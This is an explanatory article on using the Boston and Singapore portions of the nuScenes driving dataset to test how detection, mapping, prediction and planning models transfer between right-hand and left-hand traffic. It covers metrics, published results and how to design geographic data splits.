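# Testing driving models across cities with the Boston and Singapore parts of nuScenes

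## The nuScenes data and the tasks tested on it

nuScenes is a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Researchers use it to train and compare the software behind self-driving cars. The company nuTonomy, now Motional, released it in full in 2019. Traffic in Boston keeps to the right of the road and traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, while the recording cars and their sensors were of the same kind in both cities. This allows a fairly simple experiment: train a model on one city, test it on the other, and compare it with a model that trained in the test city. How much the comparison means depends on what the data contain and on what the model has to produce.

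### The recordings

nuTonomy began a trial self-driving taxi service in Singapore's One-North district in 2016. For the dataset it used two Renault Zoe electric cars with human drivers at the wheel. Each car carried six cameras that together covered the full circle around it, five radars, and a lidar, a spinning laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points out to about 70 metres. Radar reaches further than lidar and measures speed directly, but it places objects less precisely.

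Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (*nuScenes*, 2019) picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand from 15 hours of driving. They looked for dense traffic, construction sites, rare objects, jaywalkers and manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes, and most of the data come from intersections. nuScenes is therefore not a random sample of driving in either city, and errors on it measure how a model performs in busier moments.

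The cameras record 12 times a second and the lidar 20 times, but annotators labelled only two moments per second, called keyframes. There are about 40,000 keyframes in all. In each one, the annotators drew a 3D box around every object from 23 classes, recording its position, size and heading. Each object keeps the same identifier throughout a scene, so its successive boxes show its path. An average keyframe contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians.

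The dataset also includes detailed maps, on which annotators drew features such as the drivable area, lanes, dividers, pedestrian crossings and stop lines. The car's position is accurate to about 10 centimetres, so researchers can place every keyframe on the map and sort the data by street. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by the dataset's makers, lists one mapped district in Boston (Seaport) and three in Singapore (One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village). Boston supplies 55% of the keyframes, One-North 21.5%, Queenstown 13.5% and Holland Village 10%. (Caesar and colleagues also name South Boston among the places they drove, but they count Boston as a single location.) Results for either city therefore cover only the mapped districts, not the whole city.

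### How much data each city has

The official nuScenes split has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The dataset's creators tried many splits and kept the one that best balanced night, rain and the two cities. Each part therefore contains both Boston and Singapore. The parts also share many streets, so a model can be validated on streets it was trained on. A city split, with training in only one city and testing in the other, requires regrouping the scenes by the location name in the metadata.

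Published counts for the two cities differ in which scenes they include. *DualCross* (2023), a study of adapting camera models to new conditions, has 467 Boston scenes and 383 Singapore scenes among the 850 with public labels. *LiOn-XA* (2024), a similar study for lidar, lists almost equal numbers of keyframes, 15,695 for Boston and 15,364 for Singapore, because its Boston figure covers only training scenes. These numbers exactly fit an early city split in *xMUDA* (2019), which kept the official validation scenes for testing. The 15,695 Boston keyframes and the 12,435 Singapore keyframes outside the test set add up to 28,130, the size of the official training part. The remaining 2,929 Singapore keyframes belong to the validation part, which has 6,019 keyframes, so the other 3,090 are from Boston.

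In trajectory prediction, each sample is one road user at one moment. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) gives the sample counts for each city. Its "train-val" set is another portion of the labelled data, for use while tuning a model.

| Public labelled data | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 467 | 383 |
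| Keyframes in official training scenes | 15,695 | 12,435 |
| Keyframes in official validation scenes | 3,090 | 2,929 |
| Prediction samples, training | 19,629 | 12,557 |
| Prediction samples, train-val | 5,855 | 2,705 |
| Prediction samples, validation | 5,138 | 3,903 |

Boston has 55% of the scenes but 61% of the prediction training samples, because a Boston scene yields about 66 samples on average and a Singapore scene about 50. (Manas and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of scenes, but it matches the share of samples.) A predictor trained on all the Boston training samples therefore gets over 50% more samples than one trained on all of Singapore's. That alone could make the Boston model better, even if driving side had no effect.

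Motional publishes the sensor data for the 150 official test scenes but withholds the object labels, which keeps the public leaderboards fair. Researchers running their own prediction tests need those labels, because an object's past track and its future path are both sequences of labelled boxes. Without them, a researcher would first have to detect and track every vehicle with some other model, and would then have no true path against which to score the prediction. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge, by contrast, the test files include one second of each road user's track and leave out only the future. In practice, a nuScenes city split for prediction, including any final test set, has to come from the 850 labelled scenes.

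### Four tasks

An object detector takes raw camera images, lidar points or both, from the current moment and at most half a second before it. It outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with one of ten classes, a confidence score, a velocity and an attribute such as "sitting" or "standing".

To score the list, nuScenes counts a predicted box as matching a real one when their centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground. The traditional measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. Caesar and colleagues rejected it for matching because a pedestrian's box is so narrow that a small error in position leaves no overlap. When they tried it, small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles scored zero.

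Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model found. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, and the nuScenes version excludes the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision values across all ten classes and matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

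mAP makes up half of the main nuScenes detection score, NDS. The other half comes from five average errors on the matched boxes, in position, size, heading, velocity and attribute, each capped at 1 and subtracted from 1:

NDS = (5 × mAP + sum of the five values of 1 − error) / 10

PointPillars, a lidar detector that Caesar and colleagues tested, had an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. Its nuScenes detection score is therefore (1.525 + 3.00) / 10, or about 45.3%. The error terms are useful in a cross-city test because mAP alone would not show that a detector finds the cars in Singapore but gets their headings wrong.

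Segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every lidar point or every patch of ground, still uses IoU. For each class, IoU is the number of points or patches that have the class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number that have it in either.

Online mapping also starts from the sensors, usually the six cameras, but its output is a map of the road. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draw lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries as lines within a 60 by 30 metre window around the car. It again uses mAP, but matches the predicted lines to those in the human-drawn map by Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other, measured in both directions. The thresholds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. Mapping mAP and detection mAP are therefore not comparable, though both run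 from 0 to 100% and higher is better.

In trajectory prediction, the model receives the map and up to 2 seconds of past positions for a vehicle and its neighbours. It predicts where the vehicle will be over the next 6 seconds, as 12 points at two per second. The past positions come from the human labels, so a drop in performance between cities on this task cannot come from failing to detect a car. Since the future is uncertain, most models output several candidate paths with a probability for each. CoverNet, an older model that Manas and colleagues build on, does this by choosing from a fixed set of 415 paths.

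The usual scores are minADE and minFDE, the minimum average and minimum final displacement error. Take the k most probable paths. For each, measure the distance in metres from the true position at every time step. Then

minADEₖ = the smallest, over the k paths, of the distance averaged over all time steps

minFDEₖ = the smallest, over the k paths, of the distance at the last time step

Suppose a car drives straight on, and a model predicts two paths of three steps each. Path A starts correctly and then swerves, so it is off by 0, 1 and 5 metres. Path B runs parallel to the car's actual path and is off by 3 metres at every step. The average errors are 2 and 3 metres, so minADE₂ is 2, from path A. The final errors are 5 and 3 metres, so minFDE₂ is 3, from path B. If the model rated B as more probable, minADE₁ would be 3, because only the top path counts when k = 1.

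The choice of k matters a lot when the training and test cities drive on different sides of the road. A model trained on Boston data might rank a path on the wrong side of a Singapore road first and a correct path fourth, so it would score well at k = 5 but badly at k = 1. For scale, Manas and colleagues list CoverNet on the standard split at 4.92 metres for minADE₁, 2.34 for minADE₅ and 10.94 for minFDE₁.

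In open-loop planning, a model plans the path of the recording car, usually over the next 3 seconds. The input is sensor data, often with ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command. The two metrics are L2 error and collision rate, and lower is better for both. L2 error is the straight-line distance between the planned position and the human driver's actual position at the same moment. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that run into a recorded object.

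In an open-loop test, the car never follows the plan. The recording continues unchanged, so other cars do not react to the plan, and a sensible plan that differs from the human's counts as an error. Fong and colleagues point out that nuScenes has become a default benchmark for planning, although it never officially supported the task. They cite work in which a planner that used only the car's own past and present motion outperformed planners with cameras, lidar or maps. If speed and acceleration are enough to predict the next 3 seconds, then a low L2 error in a new city may be very weak evidence that the planner can interpret that city's roads. Fong and colleagues want the field to adopt closed-loop simulation, where the car follows the plan and the planner makes its next decision from the car's new position.

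### Testing on data unlike the training data

Caesar and colleagues, who made nuScenes, had generalization in mind from the beginning. They called for research on how detection carries over to other countries, driving directions, road markings and vegetation. In their public description of the dataset, reproduced on the *nuScenes* page of the driving-simulation toolkit ScenarioNet, they present recordings from different continents as a way to study generalization across locations and between left-hand and right-hand traffic.

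The nuScenes paper scored three detectors on the Singapore portion of the validation scenes and found mAP 6%, 8% and 1% lower, in relative terms, than on the whole validation set. All three detectors had trained on both cities, so the figures measure how hard Singapore's scenes are for models trained on such scenes, not how well models would do without training there. *CityGen* (2026), a method for generating synthetic street scenes, includes a benchmark for testing models in a city they have not trained on. Its models train on all the Singapore scenes and are then tested on all the Boston ones.

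A distribution here is how often each kind of input occurs with each right answer. A test is in-distribution when its data follow the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they differ systematically, which is called distribution shift. Manas and colleagues run in-distribution tests by training and testing on the same city, either Boston or Singapore, and out-of-distribution tests by training on one city and testing on the other.

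The definition allows a shift to have more than one cause. The benchmark in Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* deliberately combines two. Its shifted data come from other cities and include rain or snow, while its in-domain data have no precipitation. A drop in performance on the shifted data therefore reflects both place and weather. Boston and Singapore also differ in more than their roads, for example in light, weather and vehicles, though nobody designed this combination.

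The joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y factors as P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), so it can shift in two ways. If only P(x) changes, the inputs may be unfamiliar, but the rule linking input to answer still holds. *LiOn-XA* mentions that the shape of objects varies between countries. A detector that has learned to recognize a broad enough range of buses should still find an unfamiliar one. If P(y | x) changes, the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a car turning into an empty two-way street with no markings should end up on the right-hand side in Boston and on the left in Singapore. More Boston data cannot fix this, and might make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

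The driving side can cause different kinds of shift, depending partly on the model's input. If the map input includes the legal direction of each lane, a Boston street and a Singapore street are different inputs, and the rule "follow the lane direction" is correct in both cities. If the input contains only the outline of the drivable area, the two streets can look identical even though the correct answers differ. Two predictors with the same architecture could therefore fail in Singapore for different reasons because only one had lane directions in its map.

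## What changes for a driving model between Boston and Singapore

A difference between two cities can affect a model only if it reaches the model's input. Most models that researchers test on nuScenes take one of three kinds of input. A map-and-track predictor, such as the one that Manas and colleagues use, receives a view of the scene from above, with the road layout and the recent paths of vehicles. A camera model receives images and has to find the road and the vehicles in them. A speed-only planner receives only its own car's speed. Fong and colleagues pointed out that planners of roughly this kind do well on nuScenes.

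### The same junction in both cities

As an example, a car drives north towards a crossroads of two-way streets, each with one 3.5-metre-wide lane in each direction.

In Boston, the car is in the eastern lane of its street, and oncoming cars use the western lane, to its left. To turn right, it follows the near corner onto the southern side of the eastern street without crossing the oncoming lane. To turn left onto the northern side of the western street, it has to cross the oncoming lane, so the driver may need to wait for a gap.

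In Singapore, the car is in the western lane and oncoming cars are to its right. The left turn is now the short one, going around the near corner into the southern lane of the western street. The right turn crosses the oncoming lane and ends in the northern lane of the eastern street.

Suppose a predictor trained in Boston has to predict the Singapore right turn from a picture that shows only the outline of the road. In its training data, cars turning right kept close to the near corner, so it predicts a path into the southern lane of the eastern street. In Singapore that lane carries oncoming traffic, and the predicted path ends 3.5 metres from the true one.

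A model trained in Boston is likely to get the timing of turns wrong too. A driver turning right in Boston has no oncoming lane to cross, but in Singapore the driver does and often has to wait. If the real car waits for two seconds while the predicted one moves at 5 metres per second, that adds about 10 metres of error. Differences in giving way can therefore add more error than differences in lane position. On left turns the model makes the opposite mistake and predicts a pause and a wide turn, when the real car makes a tight turn without pausing.

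Cars that drive straight are much easier for a model to handle, because their past path is already in the proper lane and continuing along it is correct in both cities.

A planner given only the car's speed cannot distinguish the two cities here, but one that also gets a navigation command can still fail. Suppose the turns in this junction begin and end 8 metres from its centre, so the short turn has a radius of 6.25 metres and the wide turn 9.75 metres. A planner trained in Boston learns to take the short turn when told to "turn right", but in Singapore a right turn is the wide one.

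### Why the wrong answer is a confident one

Many predictors learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a measure of how badly their probabilities fit the training data. For an input x and possible paths y, the expected loss is

−Σ P(y | x) × log q(y | x)

where P is how often each path follows that input in the training data and q is the probability the model gives it. The loss is smallest when q equals P. If nearly every right turn in Boston ends in the near lane, training pushes the probability of the near lane towards 100%. That number is correct for Boston. Nothing in the loss lowers it for a street in Singapore that looks the same.

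Training on equal numbers of such turns from both cities would bring the predicted probability to about 50% for each lane, as long as the input contained no information about the city. This would avoid confident wrong predictions, but to assign a high probability to the correct lane, the model needs an input that differs between the two streets.

A map with lane directions shows which side of the road traffic drives on. It links each lane to the lanes a driver may enter next, and in the Singapore junction the link from the northbound lane into the eastern street leads to the northern lane. Other vehicles can also show the side through their recent paths or, for a camera model, the way they face, so an empty street offers fewer clues.

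A model that receives lane directions as input may not have learned to use them. On two-way streets in Boston, following the lane direction and keeping to the right lead to the same driving, so both rules fit the training data equally well and no test in Boston can show which one the model learned. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the two rules conflict, so a test can tell them apart. This is probably the best reason to test in a second city.

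### Road shape, markings, traffic and appearance

Most of the other differences between the cities change what the model meets, while the right response stays the same.

**Road and junction shape.** Lanes are often narrower in Singapore than in Boston, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026). A 2-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side, but only 50 in a 3-metre lane, so a sideways error of 60 centimetres would take it over the line only in the narrower lane. Many larger junctions in Singapore also have a slip road for left turns, which leaves the main road before the crossing. A map-and-track predictor gets these shapes from its map, while a camera model has to infer them from images. A speed-only planner's only clue is its own car's speed, which may already be lower on a narrow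 street.

In the United States, yellow centre lines separate opposing traffic, but in Singapore the centre line is white and yellow lines along the kerb restrict parking. Singapore's yellow lines will therefore mislead a camera model that has learned to keep to the right of them. A map-and-track predictor avoids this problem because human annotators have already labelled the markings as dividers and lane edges.

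Signs and signals can matter for prediction even when they are missing from the predictor's input. Massachusetts lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. In Singapore, drivers may turn left on red only where a sign allows it. Without traffic lights in its input, a predictor has no data to explain why cars turn or wait, and the pattern it learns from them is specific to one city.

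**Traffic mix.** Wang and colleagues fitted traffic densities to recordings from both cities. Their distributions average about 0.8 vehicles per kilometre of lane in Boston and 0.45 in Singapore. A model trained in Singapore would therefore have had fewer examples of following and queueing to learn from. Map-and-track models and camera models both have inputs that show how busy a street is, but only camera models have to handle unfamiliar types of vehicle, such as double-decker buses. In a speed-only planner's data, dense traffic appears as slower driving and more stops.

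**Appearance.** Plants, buildings, daylight and number plates differ between the two cities, and a camera model may depend on any of them. Lidar records the shapes of trees and buildings but not their colours. A map-and-track predictor receives none of this information, because its input shows vehicles as labelled boxes on a plain map, so differences in appearance can't explain any drop in its performance in Singapore.

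### NOMAD: driving in the other city

Wang and colleagues used a simulator, where cars can leave the road and crash, to test moving a driving model from one city to another. Their recordings came from nuPlan, a large planning dataset, rather than nuScenes. For each city, they picked 4,000 nine-second scenarios at random and used 3,200 for training and 800 for testing.

The driving policy, the program that chooses a car's next movement, was first trained to copy human drivers in one city, a method called behaviour cloning. The policy receives its own speed and goal, the positions of nearby vehicles, and the lanes and road edges around it. It receives no camera images, so it is close to a map-and-track model. In the tests, copies of the policy drive every moving car. A car succeeds if it gets within 2 metres of its goal before nine seconds are up. A realism score, from 0 to 1, measures how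 closely the simulated cars' speeds, gaps and road-keeping match those of human drivers in the test city.

The cloned policy did worse in a new city in both directions:

| Policy | Tested in | Success rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Singapore | Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Cloned in Boston | Singapore | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Boston, adapted with NOMAD | Singapore | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
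| Cloned in Boston | Boston | 55.8% | 0.702 |
| Cloned in Singapore | Boston | 36.7% | 0.659 |
| Cloned in Singapore, adapted with NOMAD | Boston | 72–89% | 0.729–0.740 |

(Realism scores are only comparable within a city. The ranges cover versions of the adapted policy saved at different points in training, each with its own balance of success and realism.)

The same-target gap is 13 percentage points in Singapore and 19 in Boston. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the rise from 42% to over 90%, but the change of city cannot explain most of that rise, because even the policy cloned in Singapore fails 44.5% of the time there. A policy that copies 3,200 short recordings drives fairly poorly in any city. The Singapore gap may also be somewhat too large. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenarios come from One-North, and the training and test scenarios share its streets, so the policy cloned in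 Singapore was trained on the same roads it was tested on.

NOMAD, short for "NO data Map-based self-play for Autonomous Driving", improves the cloned policy by letting it practise on a map of the new city. It uses no recorded human driving from there as an example to copy. It works as follows:

1. A generator takes 3,200 pieces of the new city's map and creates eight traffic scenes on each, 25,600 in total. It places cars in lanes, facing the lane's direction, and sets their goals further along connected lanes. Traffic density determines how many cars there are, and speed limits determine how fast they start.
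2. Copies of the policy drive all the moving cars and learn by trial and error, a method known as self-play. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
3. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the human-like driving it started with. The policy maximizes J − 0.08 × D, where J is the usual learning objective based on the points and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between two sets of probabilities. D becomes large when the new policy gives little probability to moves that the cloned policy considered likely.

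Training takes a billion steps, or about 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The reward doesn't depend on which side of the road a car uses. The model learns the side from the map, because every start and goal lies in a lane with a legal direction. The method still uses some data from the new city. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density and speed limits from nuPlan's recordings, since their maps had no posted limits. They argue that traffic sensors and ordinary speed-limit data could replace these estimates.

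The map of the new city was essential. When Wang and colleagues gave the Boston policy the same kind of practice in Boston and then tested it in Singapore, it improved only modestly. Access to 3,200 human-driven Singapore scenarios added little to what NOMAD achieved without them, which suggests that the map supplied most of the information this kind of policy lacked in the new city.

### How much of the drop comes from the driving side

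In one Boston scenario, four cars run on a policy cloned in Singapore. Car 2 drifts left into the oncoming lane and hits car 1 head-on after 3.6 seconds. Car 4 also drifts left, and by 6.1 seconds both it and car 2 have left the road. Three of the four cars collide, and none reaches its goal. After training with NOMAD, all four keep right through the curve and arrive safely. In a Singapore scenario, two cars running on a policy trained in Boston drift right and collide head-on after 3.3 seconds.

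The cloned policies drifted to the wrong side of the road even though the maps in these experiments record the direction of traffic. This fits the argument about the two rules, since a policy trained in only one city does not need to learn which of them applies.

These crashes are not typical. The Boston policy left the road in 36.0% of its attempts in Singapore, ran out of time in 20.5%, and was in a collision in 3.9%. (Some attempts involved both a collision and leaving the road.) The Singapore policy left the road in 26.9% of its attempts in Boston, ran out of time in 33.3%, and was in a collision in 11.2%. The breakdown covers only policies driving in a new city, and some of these failures would presumably happen in the home city too.

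The collision rates may also be lower than they would be in real traffic. Every car has the same policy, so two cars that both keep left in Boston can pass each other without trouble. Among local drivers, who keep right, a car that kept left would be in the path of oncoming traffic.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of driving side directly by mirroring Singapore's map and traffic. Traffic then keeps right, as in Boston, but the streets still have Singapore's lane widths and junctions. The Boston policy's success rate rose from 42.3% to 44.0%, closing only about an eighth of the 13-point gap. Mirroring Boston raised the Singapore policy's success rate from 36.7% to 38.2%, about a twelfth of its 19-point gap. Realism fell slightly in both cases. NOMAD had about as much room for improvement in the transfer from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right in both cities.

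The mirror test shows that a drop in performance between Boston and Singapore is not necessarily caused by the change in driving side, even when the results include head-on crashes. It does not show that driving side hardly matters to driving models in general, because this policy is given a goal that is already in the correct lane. It never has to determine which lane a turning car should end in, which is the mistake in the junction example. A trajectory predictor has to do this without being given the goal. Also, only about 16% of the moving vehicles in the Singapore test scenarios had a goal more than 30 degrees away from their starting direction, so few of them had a turn to get wrong.

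### A model that barely reacts to the move

Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*, made the same move with nuScenes data and saw much smaller changes. Their method describes a scene in rough categories instead of coordinates. For each pair of objects, it records whether they are near or far, whether they are moving towards each other, how their boxes overlap or line up, and in which of four quarters around one object the other lies. The method is meant to explain an action after it has happened, for example by linking a stop to a pedestrian close to the car.

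Five one-class classifiers, one per action, learn what these relations usually look like over five frames when the recording car cruises, accelerates, stops, steers right or steers left. Each classifier then accepts a new example as normal for its action or rejects it as unusual. Belmecheri and colleagues trained the classifiers on the labelled Singapore scenes and tested them on the Boston ones, then swapped the cities. For comparison, they also trained and tested on scenes from both cities. The table gives recall, the share of each action's examples that its classifier accepted, for two of the four algorithms they tried.

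| Algorithm and data | Cruise | Accelerate | Stop | Steer right | Steer left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, both cities | 88.8% | 90.3% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Isolation forest, Singapore to Boston | 89.2% | 89.4% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Isolation forest, Boston to Singapore | 88.1% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| One-class SVM, both cities | 94.4% | 99.3% | 38.6% | 99.4% | 94.5% |
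| One-class SVM, Singapore to Boston | 62.5% | 99.5% | 36.6% | 99.5% | 57.2% |
| One-class SVM, Boston to Singapore | 93.2% | 47.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 93.2% |

The isolation forest, which Belmecheri and colleagues recommend, never loses more than 6 points. They conclude that the representation is general enough to carry over, even between right-hand and left-hand traffic. The support vector machine (SVM) is much less stable, losing over 50 points on accelerating in one transfer direction and gaining about 60 on stopping. A gain that large in an unfamiliar city is hard to attribute to good generalization.

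What the representation leaves out explains the steadiness. Belmecheri and colleagues acknowledge that it focuses on moving objects and omits roads, signs and traffic lights, so it can't show whether a car is on the wrong side of the road. Relations such as "near" and "approaching" stay the same when a scene is mirrored, and a pedestrian in front of the car is a reason to stop in either city. The quarters around each object preserve some information about left and right, but the labels describe only how the car moved. A right turn is correctly labeled "steering right" whether the car ends up in its own lane or the oncoming one.

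The classifiers may also have learned little about the actions. Their precision was 100% for every algorithm, action and city, as it would be if each test contained only examples of the action in question. A classifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score on such a test. Models did poorly when Belmecheri and colleagues used them to choose between the five actions, with data from both cities. A random forest averaged 27% recall, where guessing would give 20%. They blame noise in the data, and add that one-class classifiers have an easier task. They did not repeat the harder task across cities. Because a model that performs poorly in one city has little accuracy to lose in another, the study offers little evidence that a model can learn to recognise driving actions regardless of the driving side.

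### Nobody launches a car this way

Companies prepare extensively before taking self-driving cars to places where traffic drives on the other side of the road. Waymo runs driverless taxis in the United States and is now preparing a service in London, using steps it described in April (Waymo, 2026). It tested the system on a closed course, and local professional drivers covered tens of thousands of miles on London roads. Waymo then used that mileage to train the system in a simulated London. The software began driving on public roads only after this, with trained specialists behind the wheel.

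Waymo was aiming to offer fully driverless rides in London in 2026. By September, *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) was reporting that no such service would start by the end of the year, and attributed the delay to politics at City Hall and the transport authority as well as technical problems. The delay is therefore poor evidence about how left-hand traffic affects driverless cars. Traffic also keeps left in Tokyo, where Waymo and its partners have run trials since April 2025 and plan to go driverless in 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*).

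The British company Wayve took its system from the United Kingdom, where cars drive on the left, to the United States, where they drive on the right. In a statement carried by Automotive World, Wayve reported that with 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks, its system performed nearly as well as it did in Britain. This is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that a system with broad earlier training can adapt fairly quickly to driving on the other side of the road.

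All of this supports the objection that the city split is unrealistic, since no company would train a car in Boston alone and send it to Singapore with no local data. The test is nearly useless as a forecast of a real launch. It exaggerates the danger by leaving out adaptation to the new city, and a good score would not show that a car was ready.

Testing a model without local data helps show what it has learned, while adaptation can obscure this. After adapting to 500 hours of American data, a system might follow lane directions in both countries, or it might have one habit for Britain and another for America. Both systems would drive well in San Francisco but differ in the next unfamiliar place. A test without local data is an easy way to tell them apart beforehand.

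This defence works best when the researcher can identify the information in the input that would have given the correct answer. A model that receives only the outline of an empty street has no such information, so it fails because of the input its designer chose rather than because of what it learned.

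## Drawing the split and fixing its rules

To test a model in a city without giving it local data, the researcher has to sort the scenes by location and decide which streets the comparison model trains on, where the validation data come from, and what counts as local data. It is best to settle these rules before training, because afterwards it is tempting to prefer whichever rule gives the better result.

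### State the question

A useful question specifies the model, the two cities, the score and the data the model may use. For example, how much higher is a predictor's minADE₅ on Singapore test samples when it is trained only in Boston than when it is trained in Singapore?

Most of the split follows from the need to measure the same-target gap. The researcher needs Singapore streets for the test, other Singapore streets for training the local model, and validation data for each of the two models. The split must therefore divide Singapore as well as separate it from Boston. If Singapore isn't divided, the local model trains on its own test streets and the gap looks too large, as it probably does in the nuPlan comparison by Wang and colleagues. Testing in both directions also requires dividing Boston in the same way.

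Some questions do not require holding out a whole city. A researcher who wants to know whether a model copes with unfamiliar streets can train on both cities and split the data by street. Holding out part of Singapore is enough to test a model in a new district without also changing the driving side.

### Choose the boundary

Manas and colleagues run the city split in both directions, but most others use only one. *xMUDA* goes from Boston to Singapore. *LiOn-XA* reuses *xMUDA*'s division of the data, and *UniD-Shift*, a segmentation method from 2026, goes the same way. *CityGen* goes only from Singapore to Boston.

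*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proposes three splits for online mapping. Near Extrapolation is a same-city disjoint split. The other two are Far Extrapolation folds, each of which holds out part of Singapore. Mapping researchers need only the road map and the car's position, which are public even for the official test scenes, so these splits use all 1,000 scenes instead of 850.

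Three more splits come from work on camera models. Thomas Roddick and Roberto Cipolla separated large neighbourhoods, and the mapping model StreamMapNet later adopted their split. *UniFusion* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a "city-based" split for map segmentation. *PreSight* (2024), which gives a perception model a visual memory built from earlier drives, needed a split with a separate set of scenes for building that memory.

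| Split | Training places | Test places | New driving side in the test? | Keyframes (training / test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City split, Boston to Singapore | Boston | All three Singapore districts | Yes | 15,695 / 2,929 in *xMUDA* |
| City split, Singapore to Boston | All three Singapore districts | Boston | Yes | 12,435 for training in *CityGen* |
| Far Extrapolation, fold A | Boston, One-North | Queenstown, Holland Village | No | 30,000 / 9,000 |
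| Far Extrapolation, fold B | Boston, Queenstown, Holland Village | One-North | No | 31,000 / 9,000 |
| *UniFusion*, as described | Queenstown, Holland Village | One-North, Boston | In Boston only | 26,093 / 8,056 |
| *PreSight* | Boston, Queenstown, 32 night scenes from Holland Village | One-North, rest of Holland Village | No | Test set of 154 scenes |
| Roddick and Cipolla, StreamMapNet | Large neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods | No | – |
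| Same-city disjoint (Near Extrapolation) | Streets in every district | Other streets in every district | No | 28,000 / 6,000, plus 6,000 for validation |

Only the city split tests a model on a driving side it has not trained on. Lilja and colleagues' folds test it on a new district, though they present the folds as a test on cities outside the training set. One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village are all in Singapore, and each fold trains on at least one of them, so the model has already trained on left-hand traffic and Singapore's road markings.

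Neither fold tests on Boston, but each trains on more than three quarters of nuScenes, while a strict city split trains on only about half. Lilja and colleagues ask researchers to run both folds and report the average, because the result depends on which districts are in which set.

The *UniFusion* entry in the table is probably wrong, although it follows the paper. Qin and colleagues write that they train on Queenstown and Holland Village and validate on One-North and Boston. But all of Singapore has only 15,364 labelled keyframes, so two of its districts cannot supply the 26,093 listed for training. Boston has 18,785, and the 7,308 still needed almost exactly match One-North, where *PreSight* counts 183 scenes, or about 7,300 keyframes at 40 per scene. The other 8,056 keyframes would then come from Queenstown and Holland Village.

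If so, the description has the two sets the wrong way round, and the model trained on both left-hand and right-hand traffic. A large drop in performance on this split would then be a drop between districts. Lilja and colleagues criticised the split for making the problem much harder and for offering only one division, yet by these counts it covers the same places as their own fold A. Qin and colleagues published their list of scenes with their code, and anyone who reuses the list should count its location names first.

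Lilja and colleagues point out two other weaknesses of Roddick and Cipolla's neighbourhood split: its blocks are large and each looks much the same throughout, so each set has little variety, and it discards the official test scenes. *PreSight* makes an exception to the geographic rule, placing Holland Village on both sides of the split to balance day and night scenes. Results for that district therefore need to be examined separately.

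Of the splits in the table, only the city split in both directions suits a question about driving side. The same-city disjoint split has become a common default for online mapping in general, and Zheng and colleagues use it for their main results. They keep the standard split for object detection, reasoning that familiar places matter less when the objects move.

### Assign whole scenes

Each scene should go entirely into one set. *Towards classification-based representation learning for place recognition on LiDAR scans* (2025) follows this rule because neighbouring samples in a nuScenes scene are very similar. At 10 metres per second, a car moves only 5 metres between keyframes. Randomly assigning 80% of all keyframes to training would give 96% of the test keyframes at least one direct neighbour in the training set (1 − 0.2²), ignoring keyframes at the ends of scenes.

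For a city split this is easy, since no car drives from Boston to Singapore in 20 seconds.

Boundaries inside a city are harder to draw, because nuScenes scenes overlap and run through the same junctions. Keeping every scene whole would require large blocks like those of Roddick and Cipolla. Lilja and colleagues instead cut a scene in two where it crosses a boundary. They cut as few scenes as possible, and across the road rather than along it. Each piece is still a continuous recording, so models that combine successive frames can use it.

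Cutting scenes loses much more data in trajectory prediction. A sample with 2 seconds of past and 6 seconds of future spans 17 keyframes. A scene of 40 keyframes can supply 24 such samples, each starting at a different keyframe, but two halves of 20 keyframes can supply only 4 each, so a cut through the middle loses two thirds of the samples. If a researcher keeps the samples that span the cut, some training samples will have future trajectories that run into the test area. It may be better to leave out the few scenes that cross the boundary.

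### Measure the remaining overlap

Location overlap is the share of test samples that are less than 5 metres from a training sample on the same map. The comparison has to stay within one district because each district's map has its own coordinate system, so a position in Boston can have the same coordinates as one in Queenstown.

On the standard split, Lilja and colleagues found an overlap of 79.4% for the validation set and 85.5% for the test set. On their same-city disjoint split, the overlap is 0.9% and 1.1%, respectively, all from samples close to a boundary. Zheng and colleagues report an overlap of 2.1% for the StreamMapNet split.

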